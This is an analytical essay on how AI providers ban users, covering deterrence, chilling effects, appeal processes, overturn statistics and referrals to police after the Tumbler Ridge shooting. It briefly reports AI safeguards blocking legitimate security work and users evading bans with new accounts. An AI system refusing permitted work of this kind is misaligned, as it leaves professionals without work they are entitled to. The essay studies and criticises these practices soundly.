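Users who know what gets people banned can adjust to it, so a company's rule for banning also affects how much misuse there is. Enoch and colleagues base their practical case against statistical evidence on this kind of effect. They took the idea from Chris Sanchirico, a legal scholar who asked in 2001 why courts usually won't convict someone on evidence of bad character, even though it can make verdicts more accurate. Sanchirico answered that a person's character and past are already settled when he decides whether to commit a crime. If a court would convict a known thief largely on his record, he faces about the same risk whether or not he steals today, so the law gives him little reason not to steal.

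John is in the same position when he decides whether to buy a ticket outside the stadium. His choice hardly changes the share of gatecrashers in the crowd. If 98% of the others are gatecrashers and the court convicts on that figure, it will convict him even if he bought a ticket. If hardly anyone else is gatecrashing, the low figure will help to clear him even if he climbed the fence. Either way, he gains almost nothing by paying.

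### How much a ban deters

A sanction deters only to the extent that misuse makes it more likely. Let $S$ be what the user would lose, $p_m$ the chance of the sanction if she misuses the service, and $p_i$ the chance if she doesn't. Then:

$$\text{deterrence} = S \times (p_m - p_i)$$

Suppose a ban would cost a user $1,000 and the example service bans everyone it flags. Misuse raises her chance of a ban from 0.1% to 90%, which adds $899 to her expected loss. The threat should deter her if she would gain less than that from misuse. The difference between the two chances varies a lot from case to case:

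| Person and evidence | Chance of sanction if guilty | Chance if innocent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner in Nesson's yard, if the court convicts everyone there | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Customer at the internet café, if the company bans every account opened there | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Average user of the example service, banned on a flag | 90% | 0.1% | 89.9 points |
| Security worker on the example service, banned on a flag | 90% | 45% | 45 points |

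More accurate evidence does not always make punishment a better deterrent. Being in the yard makes guilt 96% likely and opening an account at the café makes fraud 95% likely, yet punishing people on either basis deters nobody who is already there. A flag on the example service is right only 8% of the time, but acting on it strongly deters the average user. The incentive argument therefore counts against bans based on who or where the user is, but not against most bans based on what she typed, even very inaccurate ones. Objections to a ban at 8% precision have to rest on the arguments about accuracy and fairness.

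The argument does count against some content flags, such as those on the recruiter's resumes, because the recruiter would have been no more likely to be banned if they had also attacked somebody's network. False flags also accumulate with use. If one flag were enough for a ban and each harmless message had a 0.05% chance of causing one, a user who had sent 1,000 harmless messages would have a 39% chance of being banned, and misuse would raise that chance by about 55 percentage points. After 10,000 messages, the chance would be over 99% and misuse would add less than one point, so the threat of a ban would give the company's heaviest users almost no reason to follow the rules.

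Reviewers can restore most of the gap. If they are right 95% of the time, as before, a security worker has an 85.5% chance of a ban if she misuses the service and a 2.25% chance if she doesn't, so the gap grows from 45 points to 83. For the average user, review slightly weakens deterrence, narrowing the gap from 89.9 points to 85.5, because reviewers mistakenly let a few misusers go.

### Complications

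The argument also seems to count against evidence of motive, which few people object to. A man's motive for a murder exists before he decides whether to commit it. Enoch and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the damage to incentives is one reason against relying on statistics and that other reasons can outweigh it.

They also point out that a rule that counts a person's record against him gives him a reason to avoid getting one. OpenAI's extra checks on accounts with many risky-looking requests could work this way, since a user with a clean account would want to avoid the checks. But a security worker can't avoid making such requests without giving up the work she uses her account for.

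Whether relying on statistics weakens incentives also depends on whether the harm would happen anyway. Other people will rush the stadium whatever John does, but a bus company that prevents an accident also prevents the lawsuit. If witnesses can never tell whose bus was involved and courts ignore market share, no company ever pays, so none has a financial reason to drive carefully. If courts instead always make the Blue Bus Company pay because it runs 80% of the buses, Blue saves money with every accident its drivers avoid. The smaller companies still have no financial reason to be careful, but making Blue pay is better for safety than making nobody pay. *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, a reply to Enoch and his co-authors, argues that their discussion of incentives goes wrong in important ways, and that some cases provide a better incentive argument for liability based on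 statistics than against it.

A provider that suspends a whole organisation over one member's misuse could make a similar argument. The other members did nothing wrong, but their employer can train and supervise staff, so the threat of suspension gives it a reason to prevent misuse. An honest customer at the internet café has no such control over the strangers at the other computers.

### Bans that prevent instead of deterring

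A ban also takes the tool away, which could make deterrence less important. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow works out how strong evidence should be to make society as well off as possible. He separates punishing past acts from deciding what someone may do next, such as whether to grant a driving licence. A licensing body doesn't need to deter past acts, so it weighs the harm a dangerous applicant would cause against what a safe applicant would lose, given how likely each is. It should therefore demand more confidence in a driver who will carry hazardous substances than in an ordinary one. Taking away a drunk driver's licence both punishes him and keeps him off the road, and Kaplow would add the two effects together.

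Bans are also a mixed case, and the harm they prevent can justify them even if they deter nobody. Suppose 95 of the 100 accounts opened at the internet café belong to fraudsters who would each cause another $500 of harm, and a ban would cost each of the five honest customers $1,000. Banning all 100 accounts would prevent $47,500 of harm at a cost of $5,000. Enoch and colleagues would probably accept this, since they see no practical reason to reject statistical evidence when other benefits outweigh the harm to incentives. The five honest customers could still complain that the ban is unfair, particularly if a quick identity check would have cleared them.

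Some misusers come back, though. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022), Niverthi, Verma and Kumar matched 8,551 banned Wikipedia accounts with later accounts run by the same people. In a summary of the study, Verma (2022) says that some of these people adapt their behaviour and carry on, but that people banned by mistake may return with innocent intentions. The study covers only returners whom Wikipedia identified, so it doesn't show what share of banned users come back.

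OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "recidivism" by a probably Russian influence operation that also seemed to be using other companies' models. The report's February 2026 edition says that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform, so a ban may only move it elsewhere.

Bans also deter less when users can easily return, because $S$ is then small for the people the company most wants to deter. A fraudster with a disposable account might lose $20 if banned, so a 90% chance of a ban gives him an expected loss of only $18. An innocent firm that has stored a year of work on the service could lose thousands of dollars, so the same ban may punish innocent users more heavily than guilty ones.

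A company can narrow this gap by recognising banned users when they return. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar built a program that usually ranked the right banned account first when matching a returning user, though it had access to Wikipedia's edit histories. But better matching makes a mistaken ban worse, since the wrongly banned user can't quietly start again.

### Lawful use that people give up

Innocent users also respond to the risk of a ban. If a ban would cost a user $1,000, the average innocent user of the example service faces an expected loss of $1, which shouldn't put her off. An innocent security worker faces an expected loss of $450, and she will stop using the service for her work if that use is worth less to her than $450. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it falls mainly on people whose lawful work resembles misuse.

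Kaplow argues that the right evidence threshold depends on how much harm it deters and how much good activity it discourages, not directly on how likely the accused is to be guilty. A company that followed this reasoning would demand strong evidence where bans scare off many lawful users and prevent little harm, as may be the case with fake reviews. It would accept weaker evidence where the harm is enormous and hardly any lawful activity looks similar.

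His analysis also implies that a company's number of wrongful bans can rise even when its policy becomes safer for innocent users. Suppose fear of bans has driven away all but 2,000 of the example service's 20,000 innocent security workers, and the company wrongly bans 45% of those who remain, or 900 people. If it then raises its threshold, the false positive rate for this group falls to 10%, and everybody comes back, the company wrongly bans 2,000 people. Wrongful bans have more than doubled, although each security worker on the service is much less likely to be banned and 18,000 more of them are using it.

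Researchers have measured chilling effects mostly outside AI. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) reports that traffic to 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about American internet surveillance. The Intercept (2016) put the drop for terrorism-related articles at 20%. Fear of spying is a plausible cause, but the study could only compare traffic before and after the news.

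Festic, Büchi and colleagues (*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, 2026) ran a randomised experiment with 827 internet users in Switzerland. Over six weeks, each participant read 19 notifications, each with a news article on a sensitive subject. Whether the material mentioned online tracking was random. For example, one version covered a new abortion ban in some American states, while the other covered women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared the authorities could use the data to enforce the ban.

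After reading about tracking, participants were slightly less comfortable sharing opinions, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they were comfortable searching for information on the subject fell by 13%, and the odds that they would disclose personal information by 23%. People who saw more tracking articles weren't reliably less comfortable than people who saw fewer, so the effect may not build up. The experiment measured reactions to reading about surveillance, and no participant risked losing an account.

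A German law that pushed social networks to remove hate speech is a closer parallel to bans. Festic and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Maaß and co-authors, who analysed over seven million comments on ten public Facebook pages. The share of deleted comments rose slightly in the two months after the law took effect, but the number and tone of comments showed no sign of self-censorship. However, losing one comment is a much smaller threat than losing an account.

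For AI services, the evidence is mainly testimony. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) argues that the risk of losing an account may discourage many researchers from testing models for dangerous behaviour, since they need the account for their work. It draws on the experiences of its authors and their colleagues and doesn't estimate how many people have given up such research.

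Ordinary users don't seem very inhibited so far. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Most (82%) considered chatbot conversations sensitive, but their behaviour didn't match their concern. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, relative or doctor. Only 25% of respondents knew that the police can obtain chats with a subpoena. DuckDuckGo sells a rival private service, so it has an interest in these findings, but low awareness would explain why so few people hold back. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scans conversations and may refer some threats to the police, Futurism reported an angry reaction.

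A sanction can deter misuse or discourage legitimate use only among people who know about it, so a company that publicises its bans will get more of both effects. Precise rules help, because a novelist who knows that violent fiction is allowed has less reason to stay away, and a user planning violence learns that he is taking a risk.

Human review can discourage lawful use, because some users will mind a stranger reading their messages more than they mind a program scoring them. Google warns Gemini users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see", according to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI and proposes*. Users who follow that advice will keep some lawful conversations to themselves. Reviewing only accounts that face a ban would reduce this problem, since reviewers would read far fewer conversations than if they checked every flag.

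### What mistakes cost the provider

A company loses a subscription when it bans an innocent user, who may lose months of work, but it may face a lawsuit if it misses an attacker, as OpenAI has over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Suppose a wrongful ban costs the example service $20 and a missed misuser costs it $5,000 on average. Counting only its own costs, the service saves money by banning anyone whose chance of being a misuser is above 0.4%. If it also counted the $1,000 that each innocent user loses, the threshold would be about 17%. At 8% precision, the company saves money by banning everyone it flags, even though the bans do more harm than good overall.

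With the same numbers, a company might skip review because reviewing would lose it money. Suppose each review costs $10. Reviewing all 10,899 flagged accounts would cost about $109,000, and the 45 misusers whom reviewers mistakenly cleared would cost the company another $225,000. The company would keep about 9,500 innocent customers, worth $190,000 to it. Overall, it would lose $144,000 by reviewing but spare its users $9.5 million in losses.

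These figures are invented, but they imply that companies will set thresholds too low, and review too little, where missing a single misuser could bring lawsuits or headlines. They also imply that companies will tolerate too much misuse where the victims are scattered and unlikely to sue, as with fake reviews, because missing a misuser may then cost the company almost nothing. Kaplow similarly suggests that police and prosecutors may respond to the number of successful prosecutions, complaints about abuse and embarrassment over exposed mistakes. Staff who ban accounts probably respond to similar pressures, and outsiders notice a missed attacker much more easily than a wrongly banned novelist.

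Governments can also punish providers for what their classifiers miss. In June 2026, the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's most advanced models after Amazon researchers raised a security issue. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that security leaders from companies including Adobe and Zoom urged the administration to reverse the decision, arguing that it hurt defenders more than attackers. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said that they involved prompts for defensive work and no mass exploitation. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports warnings that companies afraid of such punishment may remove abilities that defenders rely on. If Moussouris is right, the administration punished Anthropic for allowing legitimate use, which gives every provider a reason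 to block more of it.

Customers, however, push providers to loosen their safeguards. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports over 30 complaints in April 2026 on the developer site GitHub alone, including cases where the system failed to recognise approved security exemptions. Anthropic has since expanded the programme that grants these exemptions. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes three tiers of access for vetted security professionals, who face fewer blocks. Anthropic also loosened its biology classifier after users complained. Commercial pressure clearly has some effect, but it mostly protects paying professionals and large firms, and a free user who writes violent fiction has far less influence.

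These examples also concern blocked requests, which customers notice at once and can compare with one another. Wrongful bans are harder for other people to notice, and a banned customer can no longer threaten to cancel. So competition probably restrains blocking more than banning.

Requiring review before a ban would give the company another financial reason to improve its classifier, even if it cared nothing about the people wrongly flagged. If software can ban people on flags alone, a false flag costs the company only the lost customer. If somebody has to review each flag, the example service's 9,999 false flags cost it another $100,000 in reviewers' time, and cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would save $90,000 of that. The company could also save money by raising the threshold and letting more misusers through, so a review requirement works best where missing a misuser is expensive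 for the company too.

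## How do providers ban users and hear appeals?

If a company bans people on flags alone, an appeal may be the first time anybody reads the conversation. Hearing appeals also costs far less than reviewing every flag, because few banned users appeal. But an appeal can correct a mistake only if the user knows what she is accused of and her answer reaches somebody who can reverse the ban.

### Three appeal routes

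A banned Claude user can appeal by filling in a form, which requires logging in with the banned account. The form goes to Anthropic's Safeguards team, which enforces the company's rules. Anthropic promises no reply time and asks for patience on its help page because a recent launch has brought in more email.

OpenAI puts an appeal link in the email that announces a ban. A user who can't open that email can use a web form, and one who never received it can ask in the help chat. OpenAI asks for the account's ID, any relevant context about how the person used it, and the dates of any suspected break-in. Someone whose account was hacked can answer these questions easily, but a user who was given no reason for the ban can only guess what context is relevant. OpenAI promises in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) to reverse its action if an appeal succeeds, but warns that people who misuse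 the complaints process may face action themselves.

Google's AI products mostly run on a Google Account, and a user can lose the whole account. According to Google's *Your account is disabled*, she then can't use any Google service that requires signing in, or sign in to other companies' sites with Google. When she tries to sign in, she gets an explanation and can start an appeal. For some violations, Google reviews at most two appeals and warns her of the limit before she submits one. A Google reviewer re-evaluates the second appeal along with any new information, which may mean that software can reject the first.

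| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the ban | Not promised on the help page | "May" notify the user with reasons | Explanation at sign-in |
| Where to appeal | Form behind the login | Link in the ban email, web form or help chat | Button after sign-in |
| Who decides | Safeguards team | "Our team" | Reviewer for a second appeal, unstated for the first |
| Reply time | None promised | "As promptly as possible" | None promised |
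| Second appeal | Not mentioned | Staff have refused one after a final decision | Allowed for some violations |
| Data | Export, restricted after some violations | Request through a privacy portal, according to staff | Download, except after some violations |

Google's exceptions to letting banned users download their data include cases of child sexual abuse, terrorist content and account hijacking. It makes sense not to return abuse images to an offender. But classifiers tend to be wrong most often about the rarest and most serious offences, so some people who lose years of email under these exceptions may be innocent.

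None of the three help pages explains what happens to the unused part of a subscription. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a customer says their firm lost its Claude team account while its separate developer account kept working and generated a renewal bill. The firm's administrators couldn't check the bill because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. The customer wonders whether conversations about fertiliser caused the ban, and says Anthropic never replied.

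Google has separate appeal routes for some of its AI tools. In February 2026 it restricted the accounts of people who had connected outside software to Antigravity, its AI coding tool. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Google restored access for all of them on 27 February, after an earlier hint that only "eligible" users would return. A Google post in the forum thread *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?* describes a "system-wide automated unban". One user in the thread says that the outside tool had switched to Antigravity automatically because of settings left over from an old test. Google presumably had good evidence of these connections, but a connection doesn't show that the user made it on purpose.

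Google kept the rule and promised clear steps for getting an account back. Two months later, a user found a forbidden tool connected to an account, although they say they don't use it (*Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban*, 2026). Google had said it would reactivate the account within 24 to 72 hours of the appeal, but the user was still locked out after 90 hours.

Customers who use Gemini through Google's cloud service have to appeal to the cloud team. MICHELA_BARRASSO appealed on 2 September, heard nothing, then asked for help on a Google forum and learned that forum staff can't reinstate a project. In *Gemini Access Blocked for "Policy Violation"*, another customer reports waiting more than 14 days for a reply that Google had promised within two business days. The customer tried to buy a support plan to reach someone, but the system blocked the purchase.

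### How often appeals succeed

Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. The last two columns below follow from the others.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
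| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's overturn rate (the share of appeals that reverse the sanction) rose from about 3% to about 11% in the first half of 2026. Bans and appeals both grew roughly eightfold in that half-year, while reversals grew 25-fold. A larger share of bans may have been mistakes as Anthropic banned more people. Its reviewers may also have become more generous, or the kinds of bans may have changed.

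We can't settle this from the figures, because Anthropic doesn't break them down by reason. They include bans for signing up from an unsupported country. A traveller banned for that reason might win an appeal by showing where she lives, but that would not be evidence about the classifiers that read messages. Anthropic has also changed how it describes the total. The August 2025 edition mentions only violations of the Usage Policy, while the January 2026 edition adds breaches of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. That change can't by itself explain the jump, because the rate in the January edition was still 3.3%.

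The overturn rate is also not the share of all bans that are mistaken. Applied to all 11.4 million bans, 10.6% would mean about 1.2 million mistakes, but people who know they broke the rules are presumably less likely to appeal, so the true share could be much lower. The 42,000 reversals are only 0.4% of all bans, but they leave out the many wrongly banned people who never appeal, some because they opened the account once and forgot it, and others because they don't expect anybody to listen.

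If a quarter of the wrongly banned users appealed, and Anthropic recognised the mistake in half of those cases, the 42,000 reversals would imply 336,000 wrongful bans, about 3% of all bans. If only one in twenty appealed, they would imply 1.7 million, or 15%. Both guesses are plausible, and nobody outside the company can tell which is closer to the truth.

The overturn rate is also hard to interpret. If a user who appeals three times counts as three appeals, the share of people who succeed is higher than 10.6%. Some appeals were probably still unanswered at the end of June. A reversal can also be an act of leniency towards someone who did break a rule.

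A rejected appeal doesn't prove the user was guilty either. If the reviewer sees only the flagged messages and the user can't prove what her job is, the reviewer may well repeat the classifier's mistake. The cybersecurity recruiter's appeal could have failed for this reason even if somebody had read it carefully.

Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes each, reading them all would have taken about 74 people working full-time for the six months. Reading a conversation before each of the 11.4 million bans would have taken about 2,100 people at the same pace. Anthropic could therefore have staff read every appeal properly, even if it couldn't have them read a conversation before every ban. Its published figures don't show whether staff read every appeal.

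### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI doesn't seem to publish a worldwide table like Anthropic's; the closest equivalent is its annual report under EU law. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that collects official figures on account restrictions, warns that companies' disclosures aren't always directly comparable.

The figures in OpenAI's report are hard to use as a count of bans. OpenAI includes warnings in its count of service suspensions, so that count overstates how many people lost access. If OpenAI takes two actions over one piece of content, it counts both. The report covers ChatGPT and a few other services within the EU, but its list of services doesn't include the API, which businesses use to build on OpenAI's models.

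Anthropic's EU report is narrower still, covering only some features of Claude.ai from May to December 2025. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers very large online platforms (VLOPs) and search engines (VLOSEs) for the first half of that year, so it doesn't count people banned from Gemini.

OpenAI plans to release a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). That report would be more informative than Anthropic's totals if it gave bans and reversals for each kind of violation.

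### The mistaken suspensions of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI locked an unknown number of people out of their accounts by mistake. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) preserves the company's status updates. OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 pm, and about two hours later it wrote that "an issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. At 4:09 pm it declared that all services had recovered, but five hours later it was still finding more affected users. At 6:16 the next morning, it reported that those users had their accounts back and had been sent an email about their subscriptions.

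OpenAI hasn't published the cause. A faulty classifier, a billing error or a bad software update could each explain the incident, so it isn't evidence about the accuracy of OpenAI's classifiers. It does show that OpenAI can restore many accounts at once without waiting for each user to appeal.

Appealing may have left some users worse off. Madbaron (2026), who lives in the Baltics, writes in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* of waking up to a ban before most Americans were awake and appealing at once. An automatic reply upheld the ban. By Madbaron's account, OpenAI later told everyone to wait and then restored the accounts of users who hadn't appealed, but support staff told Madbaron they couldn't reopen a final decision.

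An OpenAI staff member gave a different version in the same thread, writing that OpenAI had banned Madbaron a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. (He dated the mass suspension to 5 July, which must be a slip, since the status updates give 5 June.) The two versions may be compatible, because a user who gets an instant reply can't know whether a person had already studied the account. Whichever version is right, it is worrying that support can't override a final decision or start a second review, as the staff member confirmed. If OpenAI later found that a fault had caused a ban, a user who had already lost an appeal would need somebody outside the normal support process to act.

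A second user in *Account Deactivated*, rvarella, received a ban email on 5 June itself. A staff member first confirmed a known issue and suggested a new appeal. When rvarella replied that the system wouldn't accept one, the staff member checked again and wrote that the review's outcome hadn't changed. He gave no reason, pointed rvarella to OpenAI's privacy portal for a copy of the data, and closed the thread. OpenAI may have banned rvarella for a genuine violation that happened to fall on the same day, but without a reason, neither rvarella nor other readers of the thread could tell.

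### Users' accounts of rejected appeals

More complaints followed between 24 and 26 June. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a security worker reports losing an account that OpenAI had approved for cybersecurity work. A staff member replied that the team was investigating the reported bans and had no timeframe. Some posters blamed a billing fault, and others blamed a fault in OpenAI's abuse detection. OpenAI did not later explain the bans in the thread.

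OpenAI did restore the account of one poster in the thread, and admitted in an email that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The user had paid for a subscription on 7 June and lost access on 25 June, but the restored account was on a free plan.

Most of the other reports describe instant rejections. One user in the same thread got a reply within ten minutes. In *Pro 5x account deactivated on 2026/06/26* (2026), a user sent a detailed explanation with attachments and was told almost immediately that OpenAI had already reviewed the appeal. Four days after the ban, a later message rejected the appeal as more than 180 days late. The privacy portal offered no data export and sent the user to the help centre, which replied with a general article on exporting data.

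That user also raised a point about OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which reads the files in a project folder. Those files may include logs, test data or other people's documents. If a classifier flagged something that Codex had opened by itself, the user might never have seen the text that caused the ban. An appeal could correct this only if OpenAI told the user which file was involved.

These reports come from the users themselves, some of whom may well have broken the rules. Forums also overrepresent failed appeals, since a user who gets her account back has little reason to complain. The speed of the rejections is better evidence than the complaints, because hardly anybody could read a long appeal and its attachments in a few seconds. But in *Paid ChatGPT Plus User Caught in June 25 False-Positive Ban Wave* (2026), OpenAI took five days to reject the first appeal, which is long enough for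 someone to have read it, and replied instantly only to the later ones.

Users also complained in months other than June. *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* (2026) describes how a developer living in Kazakhstan lost access on 30 March. The developer answered questions from an AI support agent, and OpenAI rejected the appeal in less than a day with a generic reply that ruled out further appeals. OpenAI never named a violation.

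In November, users on Reddit and Chinese developer forums reported another wave of account closures. According to *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news site 每经网, OpenAI's support account declined to discuss individual cases in public and directed people to the appeal link and form. OpenAI didn't give a cause or say how many accounts it had closed. Declining to discuss individual cases protects users' privacy, but OpenAI could have published the number of closures without identifying anyone.

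### Notices, warnings and pauses

Companies also use sanctions that expire on their own or that the user can lift. OpenAI, for example, gives customers in Italy 60 days to complete an age check. If they miss the deadline, it disables their accounts until they complete the check, so they can regain access without convincing anyone that they are innocent.

A downgrade is a much smaller sanction than a ban. In June 2026, one day after releasing Fable 5 with a safety document that disclosed its secret downgrades, Anthropic promised to stop hiding them. It kept the restriction itself, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and did not promise a way to contest a downgrade. Notice may be enough for a sanction this small, since a user who knows about it can reword the request or use another model.

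Warnings need an appeal more than downgrades do, because they can lead to a ban. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists "excessive or abnormal usage patterns" among the reasons for a warning, and an honest customer with a sudden deadline could produce such patterns. OpenAI lets users appeal a warning the same way as a ban. Someone who gets a mistaken warning should probably appeal it, even if she has lost nothing yet.

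In November 2026, OpenAI added a pause between a warning and a ban. When somebody appears to be looking for child sexual abuse material, ChatGPT interrupts with a warning that explains the consequences and points the person to help. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeat attempts may lead to longer restrictions, then account closure or a report to the authorities. OpenAI developed the approach with child-protection groups, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse.

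A one-day pause is a reasonable response to a flag that might be wrong. It interrupts someone who may be about to harm a child, and an innocent person gets the service back the next day. An appeal would hardly help that person, since many users report waiting longer than a day for an answer. But if the pause counts as a first violation, a mistake would still matter after the pause ends. For instance, an abuse survivor who asked about her own case would be one step closer to losing her account, and OpenAI would have removed the conversation she needed to show what she had meant.

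OpenAI uses a similar scheme for violence. ChatGPT can automatically end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A crime novelist could have a dozen such chats in a month, and pausing her account would be fair only if a person, or at least a different system, had checked what the chats were about.

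## When does a flag lead to a report to the police or a hotline?

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

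Some employees wanted to go to the police. Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, writes that they saw signs of possible real-world violence in the messages. About a dozen staff took part in the review, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu, far more than a company could assign to most flagged accounts.

The teenager opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting banned users missed. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police.

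OpenAI wrote in its letter of 26 February that it had loosened its referral criteria some months earlier and would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account now. It promised Canada a direct contact for the police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

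Seven families sued OpenAI that month. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of negligence for staying silent and of supplying a defective chatbot that didn't challenge the shooter. Students, teachers and a principal filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that these plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's public relations leadership overruled them. OpenAI says that this is false, that Chris Lehane, the executive named in the complaints, had no part in the decision, and that the investigators don't report to him.

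The two sides dispute how dangerous the account's conversations looked, how much danger should lead to a referral, and who applied the standard. They don't dispute the flag. OpenAI's ban implies that the classifier was right to pick out the account, and people read the conversations before the company decided. A more accurate classifier would not have changed the outcome in June 2025, although better detection of returning users might have given OpenAI a second chance to act.

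The word "imminent" probably mattered a lot. The shooting came eight months after the flag, so a reviewer who found no date or immediate preparation in the June messages could have applied the rule correctly and still not reported someone who went on to kill. A rule that requires imminence will tend to miss people who plan slowly. It also avoids reporting people who write something frightening in June and have given up the idea by July, and the reviewer may not be able to tell the two groups apart.

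### A lower threshold for telling the police

In 2025, OpenAI said it would go to the police only if a human reviewer found an imminent threat to other people, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reported. The April 2026 version of the policy still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but reviewers may now find such a risk even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If users threaten only themselves, ChatGPT directs them to crisis lines and OpenAI doesn't report them to the police, citing their privacy.

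Attackers are rare, so reviewers have the same problem as classifiers: looser criteria catch more attackers but also lead to many more mistaken reports. Suppose reviewers set aside 2,000 accounts a year because the users write seriously about violence, and ten of those users will go on to attack someone. A rule that requires a target, a weapon and a date might lead to 100 reports, including four of the ten attackers. A looser rule might lead to 1,000 reports, including eight. Under the looser rule, the police would receive reports on four more attackers and on 896 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or 224 for each additional attacker.

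Whether these reports are worthwhile depends mostly on how the police respond. Preventing four possible killings justifies 896 short visits from an officer. The answer is less clear if many of the 896 people lose weeks of freedom, or if officers get too many reports to check any of them properly.

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a little more than two a day. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It also didn't say how many users or conversations it had reviewed, so outsiders can't tell whether 200 is low or high.

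OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to news stories about two cases, a farmer in Brazil and a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two cases out of more than 200 can't show how often a referral was right, especially since the company chose them. OpenAI's first planned Community Safety Report will cover July to December 2026, but the company has not promised to include referrals by country or their outcomes.

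Existing public figures mostly count government requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests, but does not count referrals about violence. If the third-quarter pace holds for six months, OpenAI will volunteer information roughly 400 times, compared with about 800 government requests over the same length of time. OpenAI's own decisions to volunteer information have become a substantial source of police information about its users.

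### What happened to people the companies reported

One referral by OpenAI led to a guilty plea in Florida. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), which draws on American newspapers, describes a 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst who wrote to ChatGPT for two months about his former girlfriend. He planned to wait for her with flowers in her gym's car park by the end of the month and, if she refused to take him back, to shoot her and then himself.

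The system flagged the conversations, reviewers read them, and OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the case to the county sheriff. Detectives compared the chats with text messages he had sent the woman and arrested him on 29 May 2026. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including stalking and written threats. The judge withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. His lawyer said he had no gun.

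The detectives could check the chats against other evidence. The woman had screenshots of the man's texts and could describe his jealousy, so the sheriff's case didn't depend on whether he meant what he typed to the chatbot. A company can't make this kind of check because it can't interview the person at risk.

The outcome in Brazil is much less clear. Rijo, relying on a news report that cites the BBC, describes a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo whom the authorities accuse of talking to ChatGPT for two months about murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

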